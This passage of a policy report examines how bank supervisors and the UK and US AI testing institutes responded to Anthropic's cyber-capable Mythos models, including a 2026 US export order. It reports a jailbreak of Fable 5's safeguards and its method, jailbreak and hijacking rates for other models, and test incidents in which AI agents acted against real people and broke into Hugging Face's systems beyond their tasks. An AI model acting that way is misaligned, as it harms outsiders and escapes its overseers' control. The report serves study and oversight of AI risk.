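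Supervisors can also reach AI suppliers through the banks that buy from them. APRA found that contracts often lacked specific terms on audits, model changes or incident reporting, and it told firms to get enough transparency from their suppliers. Some authorities can also supervise suppliers directly. François-Louis Michaud, the head of the European Banking Authority, pointed out in April that his agency had gained this power over key technology suppliers to EU banks.

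But a contract governs only the bank's own use of a model. Better terms with Anthropic would not stop a criminal from attacking the bank with a rival's model or a stolen one. The regulators' documents often discuss banks' own use of AI and attackers' use of it together. The worry about Mythos was mainly about attackers. Banks can defend themselves against attacks but cannot control the source of the threat.

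Banks' defences also depend on the people who maintain their software. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, observes that some banks must wait for a vendor to write a patch, while others use open-source software whose maintainers cannot keep up with the number of flaws that AI finds. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) concludes that there is not yet a fully effective way to reduce the risk, and that any such solution would require AI developers, software companies and open-source maintainers to cooperate with banks and officials.

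Financial rules can slow repairs. Banks must test and approve changes before installing them, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can. The ESRB estimates that the time to install a patch before attackers have a working exploit has shrunk from weeks to hours. A bank that tests a patch for three days may therefore be exposed for most of that time, but skipping the tests may cause an outage. Buch asks for procedures that allow quick, risk-based repairs without losing stability, which is sensible, but each bank must still decide how to balance speed against testing.

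Smaller banks have a further disadvantage because many costs of defence, such as software licences and specialist staff, do not fall in proportion to a bank's size. The ESRB suggests that banks could share AI tools through existing industry schemes.

By late August, Bailey, chair of the FSB, the main international body for financial regulators, saw that its members could not solve the problem through banks and was asking governments to deal with it. In a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of major economies, he asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of frontier models "as a priority". He asked financial firms to prepare for disruption and recovery. FSB (2026) added only that the FSB was considering what it could do within its own mandate.

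### Who could use the model

The Fed warned banks about Mythos before it could use the model itself. On 15 July, more than three months after the meeting with bank chiefs, Powell's successor as chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for access. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, adds that it was unclear whether the Fed had gained access by late July. Anthropic had named the federal cyber defence agency and CAISI as participants in its discussions with the government, but not the Fed.

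In May, a source told Noonan and colleagues that the OCC was running its own trial of Mythos. If so, one federal bank supervisor already had the model eight weeks before Warsh told the Senate that another was still asking for it. The problem looks more like a failure to share access within the government than the government having no access.

Without access to Mythos, the Fed could not use it to look for flaws in its own systems. Its supervisors also had to rely on other people's accounts of what the model could find, while JPMorgan's security staff could see the results for themselves. Warsh asked for access to a range of new models, not just Mythos, for other institutions as well as the Fed. That would be a more lasting solution than an agreement with one developer.

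Access among banks was just as uneven. JPMorgan was the only bank in the original programme. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon had joined it by early May, while eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, according to S&P Global (2026). ING, the largest Dutch bank, and UBS in Switzerland had to work through technology suppliers that had access. In a speech on 27 April, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Michelle Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged that banks of all sizes were worried about access and described a level playing field for international banks as one aim of regulation. Anthropic's choice of partners had made competition between banks less equal, and supervisors had no power to correct this.

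Frank Elderson, the vice chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said that for banks without Mythos, "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," in an interview quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). He was right that a bank can replace old software, limit staff permissions and install available patches without Mythos. But a bank without a comparable model is less likely to find the unknown flaws in its own code that an attacker with such a model might find.

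European regulators could not require Anthropic to help. DORA sets out how financial firms must manage technology risks, but it gives neither banks nor their supervisors a right to use an outside company's model, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* explains. In June Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to its programme. According to the ESRB, the expansion reached some EU institutions but not every member state. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models because of US export controls, which Washington lifted at the end of June. A week later, Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) still described eurozone banks as excluded. The ESRB concluded that Europe could not count on early access to future models, whatever the developer intended.

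The Financial Times reported on 18 May that Anthropic had agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the FSB's members, including leading finance ministries and central banks, on Mythos and the weaknesses it had found. An FSB spokesperson welcomed talks with "Anthropic and other firms", according to KSL's *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*. A briefing is useful to a central bank that has only press reports, but it still gives officials the developer's own account of its product, and they can't try the model on a system that Anthropic did not choose to discuss.

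### A quick response to a late warning

Supporters of the regulators' approach can point to its speed. The US meeting took place within about a day of the announcement, and by the end of April authorities on four continents had spoken to banks about the danger. No legislature could have passed a cyber rule for frontier models in that time. Because supervisors already knew the banks, they could call the right executives to a meeting and follow up later. The FSB gave countries without access a way to learn from those that had it.

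Banks also began repairs early, and by mid-May large US banks were fixing scores of weaknesses. Noonan and colleagues describe executives who were alarmed at first but, after several weeks of tests, had "a long to-do list". Dimon estimated that hundreds of JPMorgan employees were working on the problem full time. The repairs also protect the banks against other AI models.

It is less clear how much of this work regulators caused. JPMorgan was already an Anthropic partner when the Treasury called its meeting, and a bank that finds a serious flaw in its own systems has good reason to fix it without encouragement. Regulators probably made more difference at firms without the model, which might otherwise have assumed that Mythos did not concern them. A comparison of how quickly such firms repaired flaws before and after April would provide evidence for this, but no regulator has published one.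 The ECB's comparison of action plans could supply part of that evidence.

Critics can reply that the regulators reacted to a press release, when Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version of the model for six weeks. Robin Vince, who runs Bank of New York Mellon, called the model an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology". If he was right, financial authorities could have prepared for this kind of model without knowing about this particular one.

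Financial regulators had been behind on AI for some time. In October 2025, six months before Mythos, Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* reported that the FSB had described authorities as being at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks. The FSB said cyber risk was among the hardest to monitor because authorities lacked data. By contrast, roughly 90% of the eurozone's significant banks already use AI, according to ECB figures in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*.

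Regulators had already taken general measures on cyber security. DORA had applied since January 2025, the ECB had tested banks' resilience to a cyberattack in 2024, and the British authorities had published advice on cyber resilience in October 2025. These measures made the quick response possible because regulators could point to banks' existing duties. But banks had still not repaired every known weakness. Buch's letter tells them to deal "without delay" with problems that inspectors had found earlier. Fixing those problems required enforcement, which neither a better forecast of AI nor a new rule would have supplied.

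In April, Bailey said that rules introduced too early may miss their target or distort the technology, while rules introduced too late may let things get out of control. This is a fair argument for waiting before regulating AI models in detail, but a weaker one for waiting to fix outdated software, which was worth doing whether or not anyone built Mythos.

An attack on South Korean banks shows the danger of concentrating on one model. CrowdStrike, a US security company, said in October that a person in China had probably carried it out with a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. South Korean officials had held urgent meetings about Mythos six months earlier. A supervisor who asked only about Mythos would have missed the tools CrowdStrike identified. The meetings may still have helped, since nobody knows how the banks would have fared without them.

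### From Mythos to advanced AI in general

By the summer most authorities had widened their attention beyond Claude Mythos. In July the ESRB used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples but cautioned that its analysis was not limited to them. In *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets (the ESAs) listed measures that firms could take under existing law against the risks from frontier models. The ESAs were also working with national regulators to clarify what they expected of firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

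Singapore moved from issuing an advisory to setting up a permanent group. By early May, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) had convened the chief executives of major financial institutions (Oh, 2026, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*). On 28 July, it announced a taskforce with the country's banking association to deal with frontier AI as a whole (Rahmat Lim, 2026, *MAS and ABS establish taskforce to strengthen cyber and technology resilience*). In Australia, participants at a roundtable between regulators and industry concluded that firms now had to turn awareness into action. *Resilience at frontier AI speed*, ASIC and APRA's published account of the roundtable, raises the question of whether firms could keep critical operations running when incidents unfold faster and affect more parties.

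By October, supervisors were asking about much more than one American model. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Fed and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. These details come from unnamed sources, but they fit the authorities' own documents, especially the ECB's letter.

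The United States reached general guidance less directly. On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of mathematical models and made clear that it did not cover generative AI or AI agents. Bowman explained that supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its purpose and that newer technology might need a different approach. The agencies then planned to ask the industry about banks' use of AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

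State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, acted before that gap closed. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk levels that examiners could use for AI (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners had suitable tools even though federal guidance stopped short of rules.

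The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for examiners. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just machines far beyond human ability, after a presidential order adopted the term in September. Examiners are to look more closely at AI whose failure would do more harm, whichever company made it. A system that approves loans without human review would deserve more attention than one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model.

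The framework is general in scope but has little force. It creates no separate rules for AI and sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An American examiner can use it to choose what to ask, while a eurozone supervisor can ask a bank why it missed a deadline in its own action plan.

The two documents also deal with different dangers. The ECB wrote mainly about attackers with powerful AI. OCC (2026) covers cyber security too, but its subject is the AI that banks use in lending, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. An examiner would have little reason to consult it at a bank that uses no AI, even though an attacker with a model like Mythos could still break into that bank.

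## Government institutes that test particular models

Many of the financial supervisors who warned banks about Claude Mythos had never used it. Britain and the United States also employ specialists who test frontier models, at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These testers can learn things about a model that press releases and briefings would leave out. But they need the developer's agreement to see a model before its release, and they cannot order anyone to change it.

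### Access by agreement

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as part of its science and technology department. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with hiring excellent technical staff for less than companies pay. They also point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

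CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The government recently renamed it CAISSI after adopting "super intelligence" as its term for AI, but most of its published evaluations carry the older name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including whether they contain backdoors. Its listed tasks include no power to demand or restrict a model.

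Testers who get an alarming result can tell the developer, who may fix the problem before release. They can also warn other agencies. CAISI works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST also lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations when the government buys AI. A developer could therefore lose a large customer because of a bad result.

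The British institute can appeal to the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter from its two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to the Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. His call may matter a great deal in the long run, but it does not restrict any model now on sale.

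### What the British testers found in Mythos

The institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview used two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model must find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Such tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many skills in sequence. The AI Security Institute therefore also used a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves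 industrial equipment. It got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so the testers learned little about its skill with the industrial ones.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no defenders or defensive software, and the evaluation did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks mostly have well-defended systems, so the evaluation did not answer the question that mattered most to their supervisors.

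The tests may also have understated the model's abilities. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

The institute plans to test models against defended networks, but realistic tests can be dangerous. In one cyber evaluation, it gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of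 its work around the end of September.

The newer version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested in May was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. On The Last Ones, it completed the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to ARY News. That rise is weak evidence of progress, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions could differ by at least this much by chance about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because the earlier version had never completed that simulation.

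### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had oversold Mythos, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several tests and caused no catastrophe when it came out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate skills.

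For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics had often compared the two models on tests where both scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

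The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits also helped pay for a larger search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers time.

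Some sceptics had also looked at results for the wrong version. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one, which it gave to its partners on 7 April. Epoch AI attributes the Cooling Tower successes to the stronger version, which suggests that the British institute's first evaluation used the early one. If so, the institute's April results described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners already had. This is a general difficulty with pre-release access, because a model that testers receive earlier may still change more before release.

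On this evidence, officials had good reason to single out Mythos in April, but no longer did by the summer. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the largest performance gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security gaps were wider. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while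 the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's tasks include helping secure American dominance of international AI standards and opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Readers might therefore distrust CAISI's measurements as well as Lutnick's announcement.

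CAISI's later work gives some reassurance. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, it chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

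p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

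NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concludes that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. V4 scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on a well-known set of science questions, but 44% to Opus's 60% on a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so a private test is harder to game, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

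Britain's AI Security Institute has a different estimate, which covers only cyber skills. It found that V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was mixed. According to NIST, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models. It seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but this offers little protection against determined attackers, who can run the model on their own machines and get around its safeguards.

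The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by 27 July. They published their findings on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In 41 exploit-development tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of result, which the leading models achieved in 20 tasks on average.

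Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the frontier, but it completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Its average was slightly above the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's best model until Mythos. Less than four months after Anthropic held Mythos back, a Chinese company was about to let anyone download a model roughly as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6.

### Whose results the public sees

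CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, many more than it has published. Since September 2025, every assessment of a named model on its public NIST news list has been of a Chinese model, most recently Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. American models appear in these reports as comparisons. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had announced a joint pre-release test of a model with the British institute, which is a precedent for more openness.

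CAISI has reasons for the difference. The president's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and American developers might be less willing to share unreleased models if the results could embarrass them. But a company choosing between an American and a Chinese model can read a government report on the Chinese model's weaknesses and little about the American model's. The White House had not published the framework under which American developers volunteer their models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

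The British institute publishes results for American models by name, but not for every company. Its April chart for The Last Ones covers nine models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, so it may have tested Google's models without including them in the chart.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. Both institutes design tests of their own, so "entirely" is too strong, but the claim is closer to the truth for the evaluations that the public can read on most American models.

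Both institutes try to give different companies' models the same tests, though the conditions vary. The British institute gave some older models fewer attempts or a tenth of the computing budget. In the Kimi K3 study, the testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. They also tested the closed American models with safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. That makes the comparison of skill fairer to Kimi K3. But while the report found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks, it has no equivalent finding for the American models, because their safeguards were off.

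Common methods would make results easier to compare. An international network of testing bodies, whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods will not determine which models the institutes test or which results they publish.

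### What consent buys

Voluntary access lets governments start testing without waiting for a law. Developers can also help testers in ways that might be hard to specify in a law, such as switching off safeguards, explaining how to get the best performance from a model, and repairing weaknesses before its release. A company that is forced to share a model may offer only the legal minimum. Taylor (2026) adds in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents.

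The British institute found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, which is good evidence for this argument. The speed of the Kimi K3 report is weaker evidence, because Moonshot had already released the model. Legal powers also need not end cooperation. Bank supervisors can compel banks to answer, but they often get what they want by asking.

The British institute's access to new models proved insecure in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*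 (Reuters, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first.

The administration had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. But a foreign government had apparently been able to cut off British testers for a few weeks with a request. A British law might not have prevented this, since American companies would hesitate to defy their own government over an unreleased model. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but it would risk getting new models later than other countries.

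The institutes also cannot easily see what developers do with models before release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. An institute that receives a nearly finished model for a few weeks would probably learn of such events only if the developer reported them.

Both institutes have begun to address this with advice. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the British institute published technical guidance in October on problems that arise while developers train and evaluate frontier models. CAISI has published practices for handling incidents during the same stages. Developers can follow this advice without showing either government their internal work.

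## The June 2026 US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a government licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. The British and American testing institutes can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but they cannot take the model off the market, as this order in effect did. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first explicit US government limit on the release of a frontier model.

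### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic gave it classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like part of a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic had reason for caution because, in its own tests, Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

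The government knew about the release beforehand. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that US officials and the British institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release. But an official cited in a Lawfare commentary said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay it and Anthropic had declined. Both accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the matter.

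Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained by then. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would receive Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

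Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Mythos. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who also said that Jassy was worried about other companies' frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials, but does not name them.

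The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday before the letter arrived. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote publicly the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the problem.

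Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. that day. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

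### What the jailbreak showed

Anthropic said on 12 June that the reported jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen this reveal a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that the model had also, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned.

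Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Based on these results, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

Anthropic is not an ideal judge of evidence against its own product, but outside experts agreed with it. After Anthropic showed her Amazon's report, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said Amazon had not claimed to get from Fable what Mythos does best, which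 is to search a huge body of code for hours and write complete, working attacks.

Sacks thought the jailbreak much more serious and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official gave Axios a better argument, saying that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Someone who fully bypasses Fable's safeguards gets Mythos 5, a stronger model than they would get by bypassing GPT-5.5's. A small gap in Fable's safeguards might therefore matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's, even if nobody has yet used it for anything worse than a weaker model could do. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also argues that if Fable's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the danger could be large enough to justify government intervention.

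The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether the models were easy to jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours probing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and whose users Anthropic had chosen. The dispute over the Korean company explains that better. According to Freifeld, Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) likewise attributes the restrictions to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.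 SK Telecom, which some press accounts identified as the Korean company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually does this through public regulations, but it can also privately inform one company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop US companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

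The order applied to foreigners inside the United States under the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore needed a licence, including any who might have worked on the repair.

Commerce had never used such a letter so broadly. The earlier letters concerned particular buyers, while this one covered every foreign national. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that it also covered people who merely used a model, whereas export law had dealt with transfers of technology. A briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), also calls the step unprecedented and says it created uncertainty for the whole cloud-computing and AI industry.

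Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers soon found weaknesses in it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That regulation does not cover a bank in France, for example. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This statute fits the models better, but it does not establish that using a model counts as exporting it.

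The hardest question for Commerce is whether remote access to Fable counts as an export of technology. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are plainly technology, and sending them abroad would be an export. But Fable's users never receive the weights. They send a prompt and get an answer, as with any online service, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend those controls to remote use of controlled technology, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

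Commerce could reply that a foreign company with access to a model might copy much of its ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, whose source code engineers can laboriously reconstruct from the version that runs on a computer. The deemed-export rule does not cover the running version, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring access to Fable under the rule.

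Rozenshtein considers another possible legal basis for the order, which is that the model's answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop, for example, tools for cyberattacks. He finds the Commerce Department's authority plausible overall. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

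### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Stamos compared this with aviation, where a manufacturer whose aircraft the regulator grounds knows which rule it broke and what it must fix.

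On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and cited progress in the talks. The Washington Examiner reports that more than 100 US institutions were approved. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, which also let foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations use the model. Fable stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it.

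Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June in a letter that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one did. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

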